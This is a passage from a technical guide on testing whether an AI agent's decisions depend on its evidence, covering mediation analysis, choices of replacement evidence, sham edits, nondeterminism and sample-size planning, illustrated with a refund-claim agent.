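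Other parts of the input may carry the same information as the record. The parcel's status may remain in the agent's memory of an earlier conversation, in a file name such as "order_8841_lost", in a message where staff apologize for the missing parcel, or in the call itself, if the agent entered "lost in transit" in a reason field. An agent that gets the status through such a *hidden channel* will seem not to need the record, and the test will understate how much the agent depends on the information. A second document that independently confirms the loss has a similar effect.

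Searching the whole input for the original value finds exact copies but misses paraphrases. The tester can also remove the record and ask the agent what status it contained. If the agent guesses better than it does from the complaint alone, something else in the input reveals the status. Canale and Soulis prevented one such leak. The model making the repair could have put advice to the agent in a free-text field, so their software deletes those fields, shortens other text, and never repeats free text in tool results.

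The tester must also decide how to treat runs in which the model makes no call. Wang and colleagues put them in a separate group, which held 19.4% of DeepEyes's runs on the visual search benchmark and 5.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. A score for each call can't cover those runs, so its average describes only the questions on which the model zoomed in. In the refund logs above, 900 of the 1,000 claims with lookups were hard, so the average gain on claims with lookups is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 points, compared with 20 across all claims. For the natural effects, the tester must also state what counts as the record when there is no call, such as an empty field or no mention of a record.

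Removing random variation between reruns is difficult. Shah notes that commercially hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the likeliest next word, because the arithmetic depends on which other requests the server is processing. A model on a local machine, handling one request at a time from a fixed random seed, did replay exactly. When reruns vary, $Y(1, r)$ is a probability rather than a single decision. If the agent approves a claim 70% of the time, two runs with the same record disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A raw flip rate would include these disagreements even if the evidence had no effect, but they don't bias the average effect.

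### Runs with several steps

Suppose that when the record reads "delivered", the agent sometimes writes a note that the claim may be fraudulent. The note makes the agent more likely to request the courier's doorstep photo and stricter when it decides the claim.

```
record ──> fraud note ──> photo ──> decision
               │                       ▲
               └───────────────────────┘
```

(The record can also affect the photo request and the decision without the note. The diagram omits those arrows.)

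The note confounds the tester's estimate of how much of the record's effect passes through the photo, and the record itself prompts the note. This is *treatment-induced confounding*, which *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) defines as a treatment affecting an intermediate variable that then influences both the mediator and the outcome. If the tester ignores the note, its influence is wrongly attributed to the photo. Comparing only runs with the same note, as one would compare claims of equal difficulty, leaves out the part of the effect in which the record prompts the note and the note prompts the photo. Ordinary data therefore don't identify the natural effects through the photo without further assumptions, even if the logs contain every note.

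*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that earlier mediators cause this problem for later ones. This is normal in agents, because each step's input usually includes all the earlier steps.

#### The recanting witness

Path-specific effects have a related problem. Isolating the route from record to note to photo to decision requires the note to be as it would be under "delivered" when the agent considers requesting the photo, but as it would be under "lost" when the agent makes its decision. Avin and colleagues call a variable that must take different values on different paths a *recanting witness*. In their AZT example, the recanting witness is pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading to antibiotics. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

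Their proof that experiments can't identify an effect with a recanting witness rests on a pair of systems that look identical in every experiment on the observed variables. As refund agents, they would behave as follows on three equally common kinds of claim:

| Does the agent write a fraud note? | Agent A, "delivered" | Agent A, "lost" | Agent B, "delivered" | Agent B, "lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
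| Claims of kind 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Claims of kind 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Claims of kind 3 | yes | no | no | no |

Both agents write notes on two thirds of claims when the record is "delivered" and on one third when it is "lost". But changing the record changes A's note on every claim and B's on only a third. An experimenter who tries only one record per claim, and doesn't know which kind each claim is, can't distinguish the agents.

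Running each claim with both records distinguishes them, provided the decoding is repeatable. To measure the path-specific effect, the tester must then build a transcript that keeps the photo request that the note prompted but omits the note itself, so that the agent decides without it. The agent may react to the unexplained request, which would break consistency. If the suspicion exists only inside the model, editing the transcript can't remove it.

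According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), standard assumptions still identify the outcomes needed to calculate the effects of the direct route and of the route that reaches the photo without the note. They also identify the combined effect of the two routes that use the note, but not each one's share.

#### Freezing, rerunning or combining the later steps

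Changing the record while freezing the later steps measures the record's direct effect, but any frozen text that repeats the original record can still pass its information to the output. For example, if the frozen note contains "the courier lost this parcel", it contradicts a new record marked "delivered".

Freezing also hides the value of evidence that helps an agent find other evidence. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a search agent on questions that need facts from more than one document. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. A retrieved passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage was useless to a model that read it alone, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

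One study deleted each document that an agent had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that step. In 35.7% of 23,322 cases, the document didn't improve a separate reader's answer, yet deleting it made the run worse on balance. "Worse" could mean a poorer next search, extra turns or a poorer answer, and the count includes very small changes, so the figure isn't the share of documents that changed an answer. It does show how often a test confined to one step can miss a document's effect on the rest of the run. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about games between agents, where changing one action alters the history behind every later decision.

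Rerunning the later steps captures all of this, but it measures the total effect, including any attempts to recover from strange evidence. It also makes every later random choice again. Suppose the agent makes a random slip at its last step in 30% of runs, and the tester picks a run that failed for that reason. If the tester restarts it from the first lookup and changes nothing, 70% of the reruns succeed, and the first lookup looks like the cause of the failure. To avoid this, Shah locates the cause at the latest step from which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome.

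A better test of dependence compares reruns that use the replacement record with reruns that use the original one. Canale and Soulis score repairs similarly, as the success rate of five reruns with the new action minus the success rate of five reruns with the agent's original action.

The tester can also treat the note and the photo as one mediator and measure their joint effect. This avoids a recanting witness because the note keeps the same value everywhere it is used, but the result doesn't separate the photo's effect from the note's.

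If the photo needs its own figure, an *interventional effect* can provide one. As *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains, these effects describe interventions that a future study could conceivably carry out. Instead of the photo result that a particular claim would have had, each claim gets a random draw $G(r)$ from the photo results that occur under record $r$, counting "no photo" as a result:

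$$\mathbb{E}[Y(\text{lost}, G(\text{delivered}))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{lost}, G(\text{lost}))].$$

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) notes that the interventional direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. The indirect effect can also be nonzero when the record doesn't affect the decision through the photo on any claim. Suppose that on half of the claims a "delivered" record leads to a photo that never matters, and on the other half the agent never requests a photo, though one would change its decision. Drawing from the whole pool gives photos to half of that second group and changes a quarter of all decisions. Drawing from repeated runs of the same claim avoids this mixing and keeps the agent from seeing a photo of another customer's doorstep.

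### The front-door criterion

Logs can sometimes identify an effect even when unrecorded factors influence both the cause and the outcome. Pearl's *front-door criterion* allows this if the whole effect passes through a mediator, nothing confounds the cause and the mediator, and the cause accounts for any confounding between the mediator and the outcome. The usual illustration supposes that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. With the complaint $q$ as the cause and the record $r$ as the mediator, the formula would be

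$$P(y \mid do(q)) = \sum_r P(r \mid q) \sum_{q'} P(y \mid r, q')\,P(q').$$

It first finds how the complaint changes the record, then finds how the record changes the decision among claims with the same complaint, and combines the two effects.

A language model has the question in its input when it answers, so the question can affect the answer without going through the record. One example is the agent that approves exactly when a complaint mentions frozen tracking, as half of them do. If a few records disagree with the complaints, so that the logs contain every combination of complaint and record, the inner sum is 50% for either record. The formula then predicts 50% approval for either complaint, which implies no effect, although changing the complaint moves approval from 0% to 100%.

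The claim that an output depends on evidence therefore has to rest on changing the evidence directly while the complaint stays fixed. (Somov and colleagues cite the front-door criterion, but their results come from direct edits and don't need it.)

### Checklist

Here "dependence" means dependence on the content of the evidence.

| Assumption | Check | Likely bias if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty doesn't decide which claims get a lookup | Assign lookups at random, or run every claim both ways | If hard claims get more lookups, the lookup looks less useful than it is |
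| Each rerun starts from the same state | Replay the recorded actions and compare every tool result | Leftover memory of the first answer understates dependence; other differences can push either way |
| The edit changes only the evidence | Put the original evidence back through the same software and compare with untouched runs | Reactions to the edit usually overstate dependence; distrust of the new record understates it |
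| No hidden channel carries the original evidence | Search the full input, then remove the evidence and ask the agent what it said | Understates dependence |
| The mediator has a stated value when there is no call | Report runs without calls separately | Overstates the average benefit if the agent calls mostly where calls help |
| Reruns with the same evidence agree | Repeat runs without changing anything | Overstates the flip rate; leaves the average effect unbiased |
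| The treatment of later steps fits the chosen effect | Compare frozen runs with full reruns | Freezing misses evidence that guides later searches; rerunning adds the effects of recovery attempts |
| The comparison runs are also reruns | Rerun with the original evidence from the same step | Comparing with one selected failure overstates the effect of early steps |
| No step lies on both a blocked and an open path | Draw the graph and look for a recanting witness | Either direction; use a joint effect instead |
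| For front-door estimates only, the question acts solely through the evidence | Hold the evidence fixed and change the question | Misses the question's direct effect, and so understates its total effect when both routes push the same way |

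## Choosing what to put in place of the evidence

The refund agent's record had a measured effect of 0.12 when compared with an irrelevant record and 0.30 when compared with an empty reply, so a tester has to choose the replacement carefully. The six main options below range from removing everything to changing a single fact.

### The options

**Deletion** produces a blind run, which shows what the system answers from its prior. The difference from an ordinary run is the effect of having the evidence at all, including any effect of its mere presence. Deletion suits an overseer who worries about failed uploads or broken tools, because evidence really does go missing in those cases. It can leave odd traces, such as a tool call with no reply or a question about "this image" with no image attached. (Telling the model that the image is missing is a further change, with effects of its own.)

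**A blank or noise** removes the content of the evidence but still gives the model an input, so it takes out less than deletion. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) had models choose driving actions from pictures of roads. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action as with the original picture on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only about 10% when the image was deleted. A tester who had only deleted the image would have concluded that the model relied heavily on the road. Blanks are easy to make and need no editing, but they are rarely neutral. A plain grey picture, for instance, is unlike most training images.

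**An unrelated real item**, such as a weather report in place of a delivery record, looks normal on its own but contains no information about the case. Substituting one shows whether any realistic input would have had the same effect. However, the item doesn't fit the question, so the system may refuse to answer or repeat the tool call until it runs out of attempts.

**An item of the same format from the same source** avoids most of that mismatch. For the refund agent, this is another customer's delivery record with the name and order number changed to match the claim. For a zoom tool, it could be a random crop of the same image. The call, layout and length stay roughly the same, so the comparison measures the effect of the record's content. This makes it a good default for auditing a working agent. However, all the remaining differences between the two records are introduced at once, so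 the comparison can't show which detail mattered.

The two items in each pair also need to require different answers. In the driving study, the model MiniCPM-V-4.5 always changed its action when the image was removed or replaced with a blank or noise, but it kept the same action on 98.6% of frames when the replacement was a picture of another scene. Its action depended on having a road picture, but hardly at all on which one. That would be a fault only if the two roads required different actions.

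**A minimal edit** changes "lost in transit" to "delivered" and leaves everything else alone. It measures the effect of one fact, and the tester can say in advance what the new answer should be. But a parcel marked "delivered" should also have a delivery date and a final scan, so the tester must change those fields too or risk measuring the agent's reaction to a contradictory record.

**An edit that contradicts the prior** is a minimal edit that introduces a fact conflicting with what the system would have said anyway. If a document names Hamburg as the capital of Germany and the model answers "Hamburg", the answer almost certainly came from the document. This is the clearest way to show that evidence can override the prior, provided that a run without the planted claim confirms what the prior is. The edit also tests how readily the system accepts a surprising claim. A model that answers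 "Berlin" may have read the document and rejected its claim, so this edit is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary evidence affects its answers.

### When the input is merely unfamiliar

Any of these replacements can change the output because the input is now strange, rather than because information is missing. Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, where a common test was to black out supposedly important pixels and measure the loss of accuracy.

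Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held a lot of usable information, and much of the original model's drop in accuracy probably occurred because the altered images were unlike any in its training data. Hooker and colleagues concluded that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

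Retraining the model on the altered inputs separates the effect of losing information from the effect of seeing unfamiliar inputs. But it produces a different model, so it can show that the information was available, not whether the deployed system used it. It also takes a lot of compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts retraining among the more defensible checks of this kind, but notes that researchers have applied it only at small scale.

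Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 explanation methods and found that they removed inputs in many ways, including zeros, blurring and separately trained models. They argued for averaging the model's output over the values that the missing part could plausibly have, given everything still visible. For the refund agent with complaint $q$, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1, R) \mid Q = q],$$

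where the tester draws the record $R$ from those that normally accompany such complaints. Every input then looks realistic. But if 90% of similar complaints come with a "lost" record, most of the draws match the original, and the effect looks small even for an agent that reads every record. The average shows what this record adds to what the complaint already suggests. To learn whether the agent would respond to "delivered", the tester has to supply "delivered".

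Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and showed that it skews errors towards particular answers. When they blacked out square patches of an image, an older type of classifier increasingly gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which describe the pattern of black squares. Its answers changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, could skip the missing ones entirely, and it mostly kept its original answers.

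The bias also appears in medical systems. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumor visible. Like Jain and colleagues, they measure the bias by how far masking shifts the overall mix of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'(c)\,\log\frac{p'(c)}{p(c)},$$

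where $p(c)$ is the share of answer $c$ on normal inputs and $p'(c)$ its share on masked ones. If masking irrelevant fields cut the refund agent's approvals from 60% to 20%, the shift would be about 0.33 (with natural logarithms). The measure is informative only when the masked parts shouldn't matter, because removing relevant evidence ought to change the mix.

Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple linear correction to the model's output scores often reduced the bias at least as well as retraining did. More realistic fill values gave inconsistent results. The correction needs access to output scores, which many commercial models don't provide. In a dependence test, it could also erase part of a real effect of the missing evidence, because the method fits the correction to make answers on masked inputs match answers on whole ones.

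Modern models that take both images and text also have this problem. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced missing images with blank pictures, zeros or random numbers. Most of these replacements did little better than text alone, and some made accuracy and confidence estimates worse.

### The same task with three replacements

In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete a speaker's message about a pictured object on a table. The four options combined "I prefer" or "You prefer" with "mine" or "yours", so guessing would score 25%. In an additional test, they replaced the picture in three ways. The table below shows the accuracy of the three strongest models.

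| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.633 | 0.266 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.391 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.484 |

GPT-4o scored 0.703 without seeing the scene because the prompt names the speaker, the person looking at the object, and the object's owner, which together determine the answer. The score therefore measures how well GPT-4o infers the answer from the text, rather than lucky guessing or memorization.

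The difference between 0.633 with an empty image and 0.703 may be due to chance. If each condition had 128 trials, one for each object in the study, the gap is nine answers.

GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.266 is close to guessing. The text still contained enough information to determine the answer, so lost information can't explain the low score. GPT-4o may have searched the unrelated picture for the characters and trusted what it found over the text. Or it may have replied that the picture didn't match, which would be scored as an error. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

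Replacing the real image with an unrelated one, rather than removing it, makes the real image's apparent benefit 43.7 points larger for GPT-4o and 9.3 points smaller for Llama-4-Scout. Dong and colleagues take the drops in these conditions as confirmation that visual information contributes to performance. The unrelated-image result is weak support for that, because an unrelated image can distract the model and lower its score even if the real image doesn't help.

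*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found a different pattern on other benchmarks. Models fell almost to chance with no image, but most stayed well above chance with a black or blurred one. A blurred image may still hold clues, but a black image holds no more information about the question than no image does. The difference between the black-image and no-image results must therefore come from how the models react to a missing image.

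### Edits with a known consequence

A changed answer is much more convincing if the tester knows what it should have changed to. Somov and colleagues provide the fullest example of this design. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks, using a fixed rule to determine the correct answer after every edit.

| Benchmark | Intermediate step | Edit | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | True/false rubric for a student's chemistry answer | Flip rubric entries | Grade | 1,233 |
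| AVeriTeC | Yes/no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | Supported or refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | Query that checks a statement against a table | Change a column or operator | True or false | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Line-by-line trace of a short program | Change a variable's value | Program's output | 788 |

In one chemistry case, the model marked seven rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false and presented the edited rubric as if the model had written it. The model then gave a 6, which was correct.

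Let $m$ be the model's own intermediate step, $y$ its answer, and $C$ the fixed rule. After the edit, these become $m^*$ and $y^*$. Somov and colleagues report two scores:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = P\big(C(m) = y\big), \qquad F_{\text{Strong}} = P\big(C(m) = y \ \text{and}\ C(m^*) = y^*\big).$$

$F_{\text{ID}}$ is the share of cases in which the answer fits the model's own step. $F_{\text{Strong}}$ also requires the new answer to fit the edited step. The difference between them is the share of cases that meet the first condition but not the second.

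On three of the four benchmarks, the average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points. On TabFact it was only about 7, because the models' answers matched their own queries in only about 29% of cases to begin with, which left little room for consistency to fall. The smaller gap is therefore not a sign of better performance.

Larger models did not always follow edits better. On the programming benchmark, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent in 74% of cases before the edit but in only 16% both before and after. The prompt still contained the program, so the model could work out the answer without the trace. Suppose the program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace shows an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the trace implies an output of 14, but the program still gives 8.

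The models followed edits that introduced errors (*counterfactual edits*) more often than *corrections*, most clearly on the chemistry and table tasks. Part of this gap may be due to difficulty, since corrections were possible only where the model had made a mistake, and those were probably harder cases.

A model might also fail because it can't apply the rule, for example by adding up rubric scores incorrectly. To test this, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applied the rule for them. The models only had to pass the edited step to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the final answer. Most of the remaining gaps were below 3 points, but two small models had gaps of 26 and 18 points on the chemistry task.

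The paper takes this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the computation. But the tool stops a model from ignoring the step and answering from the original question, which could also explain the smaller gap. The paper favors this second explanation for the programming task, and the strongest models' poor scores there support it. Instructing models to prioritize the edited step had mixed results. It raised Qwen-3 8B's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry, but the most forceful wording lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking.

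Editing a model's intermediate step is similar to editing its evidence, but the model may have good grounds to reject the edited step because it can still see the material it used to write the original. A delivery record comes from outside the model and may be the only source for the information it contains. A model could therefore ignore edits to its own rubric and still read records carefully.

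The design carries over well. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund the price shown in the record, minus any voucher. With a $5 voucher, changing the price from $40 to $70 should raise the refund from $35 to $65. An agent is unlikely to reach $65 by accident. If the only possible answers were "approve" and "reject", a confused agent that flips between them would often give the expected one.

### Sham edits

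Even a careful edit can introduce unintended changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues studied this in *RATE* (2024), which looks at reward models, the models that score text and help to train other models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite text to change one attribute, and found that it also corrected typos without being asked.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The result also scored −5.6, so the first letter made no difference and the typos had caused the whole change.

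A tester can have a model rewrite a delivery record to change "lost" to "delivered", have it rewrite the result back to "lost", and then compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite is a sham edit, because it has been through the same rewriting process but has the original content. Reber and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute being tested. The second assumption would fail if, for example, clumsy wording made the agent less likely to accept "delivered" records but not "lost" ones.

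A simple sham is enough for a simple edit. If the test edit changes the parcel's status, the sham can change the courier's depot in the same record. Suppose the agent approves 90% of claims with the original record, 84% after the sham and 30% after the test edit. Of the 60-point drop, 54 points are then due to the status and 6 to the editing itself.

Comparing evidence deletion with a sham edit, such as deleting neutral text, can change a study's conclusion. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) examined models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. Deleting evidence from papers changed one model's score by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, up or down. But it lowered the score by only 0.031 more than deleting neutral text did, with a 95% interval for the difference in score change from −0.073 to 0.011. The comparison included only 93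 papers, so a small effect remains possible, but the 0.125 average does not show that evidence raised the model's scores.

Other effects remain when compared with those of sham edits. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) looked at questions that a model had answered wrongly from retrieved documents. Relative to sham edits of matching length and position, adding supporting text raised accuracy by 22.3 points and deleting unhelpful text by 10.1.

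### Validating a replacement

Automatic checks catch broken edits but not implausible ones. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) swapped names in about 99,000 question-and-document pairs for other names of the same type. A random sample of 200 passed every automatic check, but one document in the collection gives an actor's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" because the software replaced "Chicago" wherever it appeared. A model that rejects that document may be doing so because the location is implausible.

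*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter process. The editing model must change nothing else, not even awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit impossible. A separate model judges each result, and software checks features such as length and leftover words. The process discards any edit that fails.

A tester can combine these ideas with the checks described above:

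1. Write down which fact will change, which other fields must change with it, and what the correct new answer is.
2. Replace exact values with ordinary software where possible. If a language model has to do the editing, let it decline.
3. Check automatically that the old value is gone, the new one is present, and the length and format are still normal.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test read a sample and mark anything odd or contradictory.
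5. Run a sham edit through the same process. If it changes many outputs, fix the editing before testing anything else.
6. Read some of the system's responses to the replacement, looking for refusals, comments about strange data, or one answer that suddenly dominates.
7. Repeat the test with a different kind of replacement. If the results disagree, report both, and say what each one compares.
8. Report how many cases the checks removed. Ju and colleagues could edit only 56.7% of their original questions, mostly because the other answers weren't recognizable names, so results from such a set may not apply to the rest.

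## Planning the runs and separating effects from noise

Even with a good replacement record, a tester has to separate the record's effect from the agent's randomness. If the agent approves a claim 70% of the time regardless of what is in the record, the flip rate is 42% even though the record has no effect.

### What a flip rate measures

Let $p$ be the probability of approval with the original record and $q$ the probability with the replacement. The tester can subtract the average disagreement between runs with the same record from the disagreement between runs with different records:

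$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{different records}} - \underbrace{\big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{same record, averaged}} = (p-q)^2.$$

If replacing the record lowers approval from 70% to 30%, two runs with different records disagree 58% of the time, and two runs with the same record disagree 42% of the time. The 16-point difference understates the true shift of 40 points. A 10-point shift would raise disagreement by only one point, so small effects are very hard to find this way. It is better to run each claim several times with each record and subtract the approval rates.

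The *rerun baseline* is how often runs with the same evidence disagree, and measuring it requires rerunning both conditions. Suppose the replacement raises approval from 70% to 95%. Runs with different records then disagree 32% of the time, which is less than the 42% from rerunning the original alone. A tester who reran only the original would miss a 25-point effect. Reruns with the replacement disagree 9.5% of the time, so the correct baseline is the average of the two, about 26%.

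Over many claims, the excess is the average of the squared shifts. An excess of 16 points could mean that every claim shifts by 40 points, or that 16% of claims switch completely and the rest don't move. Repeated runs of each claim can distinguish these cases.

A rerun baseline accounts for random sampling but not for the model's sensitivity to edits in general. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. In another experiment, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than random sampling would produce, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not significantly larger than with paraphrasing. This comparison is strict because paraphrases can slightly alter the meaning, so some of the 12 effects may be real but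 small.

A dependence test needs a sham edit as well as reruns, and the sham should change about as much text as the test edit. On one of the medical tasks, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%.

### Fixed seeds and zero temperature

Neither setting the temperature to zero nor fixing the random seed guarantees identical outputs from a hosted model.

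Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B, given one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The server's load affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Software that keeps the order fixed made all 1,000 texts identical.

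Testers who run their own servers can use deterministic inference software, but it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its system, which can also repeat runs at temperatures above zero.

Customers of hosted models have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that a fixed seed makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" and that a fingerprint helps users notice changes to OpenAI's systems. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that they tend to vary more when requests allow longer outputs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if the user changes the temperature from its default.

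This variation matters most for undecided cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it barely affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Perfect repeatability wouldn't be enough, because a fixed seed replays one set of random choices, which may be unusual. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), scores that were stable under one seed changed considerably under another.

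Zero temperature also changes what the test measures. For a one-word decision, it turns any approval probability above 50% into certain approval. The test then misses a fall from 95% to 60% but records a fall from 51% to 49% as a complete reversal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The tester should use the deployed system's settings and average over repeated runs.

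### The plan

1. Choose the unit of analysis. For the refund agent it is the claim, not the run. Ten runs on each of 100 claims produce 1,000 decisions but still cover only 100 claims, so the tester should average the runs for each claim first.

2. Run every claim with both records. This *paired design* compares each claim with itself, so differences in difficulty between claims largely cancel out. Mix the two conditions in random order, because a provider might update the model halfway through the test.

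3. Decide how many times to repeat each claim. With $n$ claims and $K$ runs per record, Miller's formula for the squared standard error of the average difference becomes
$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right),$$
where $\omega^2$ is the variation in the true shift from claim to claim, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average random variation of single runs with each record. Repeats shrink only the random variation. For a fixed total number of runs, new claims therefore reduce the error at least as much as repeats do, but the rerun baseline needs at least two runs with each record.

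4. Write down the main outcome before running anything. A tester who can choose afterwards between the approval rate, the flip rate and the refund amount may pick whichever happens to look significant.

5. Decide how to count refusals and invalid answers. Suppose the agent approves 90 of 100 claims with the original record and rejects 10. With the replacement, it approves 40, rejects 10 and asks for more information on 50. Dropping the unfinished claims gives approval rates of 90% and 80%, which hides a 50-point fall in approvals. The simplest solution is to count "no decision" as a third outcome.

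6. Keep related cases together. One customer may file several claims, or one answer may contain several statements that the tester checks separately. A *cluster bootstrap* draws whole customers or questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the effect for each draw. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

7. Correct for the number of comparisons. If a tester tries six replacements that have no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 26% (for independent tests). Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison made, not just those the user wants to report.

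How much repeated runs help depends on the source of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between runs was usually larger than variation between questions. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, pairing results by question and averaging over runs cut the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Those figures come from comparing the accuracy of different models, so a small pilot is needed to check whether the same holds for a change of evidence.

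Repeats also make verdicts on individual cases more reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) classified whether a model refused harmful requests. A single run matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0.

Refusals can distort results, and so can treating related cases as independent. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that models answered "I don't know" to between 15% and 52% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. They resampled whole questions because one answer could contain up to seven cited statements. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times too small.

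### How many cases to run

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in approvals from 70% to 60%. A common standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If the tester uses different claims for the two records, the number needed for each record is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.10^2} \approx 353.$$

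With the same claims in both conditions, the number depends on how often the two decisions disagree. If 15% of claims go from approval to rejection and 5% go the other way, then 20% of pairs disagree and

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.20} + 0.84\sqrt{0.20 - 0.10^2}\right)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 155.$$

Pairing doesn't always save so much. If every claim had a 70% chance of approval with one record and a 60% chance with the other, 46% of single-run pairs would disagree. The claims would be equally difficult, so pairing would have no differences in difficulty to cancel. Repeating each pair of runs would then reduce the number of claims needed but not the total number of runs.

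| Design | Claims | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different claims for each record | 706 | 706 |
| Same claims, 20% of pairs disagree | 155 | 310 |
| Same claims, 46% of pairs disagree | 359 | 718 |
| Same claims, all equally difficult, five runs per record | 71 | 710 |

A test in which no output changes also has limited precision. If the true rate of change were 3%, 100 independent claims would show no change about 5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with any rate up to about 3%, and lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 claims. If the 100 claims came from 20 customers, and each customer's five claims always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 14%.

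### Floors, ceilings and saturation

If an agent approves 97% of claims when it has no record, a "lost in transit" record will seem to have little effect even if the agent reads it carefully, because the approval rate can barely rise. Evidence for rejection has the same problem with an agent that almost never approves. Saturation can also occur when a model is already sure of its answer before it calls a tool.

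Some measures stop working near a ceiling. On one task in Yang and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer to 99 of 100 cases. In simulations based on that task, two measures of agreement between answers never detected an effect, however large the researchers made it. Measures based on the model's probabilities still worked.

The tester can sort claims by how often the agent approves them in blind runs and report each group separately. These hypothetical results are for 200 claims:

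| Approval in blind runs | Claims | Change after adding "lost" | Change after adding "delivered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 40 | +60 points | −10 points |
| 20% to 80% | 60 | +40 points | −40 points |
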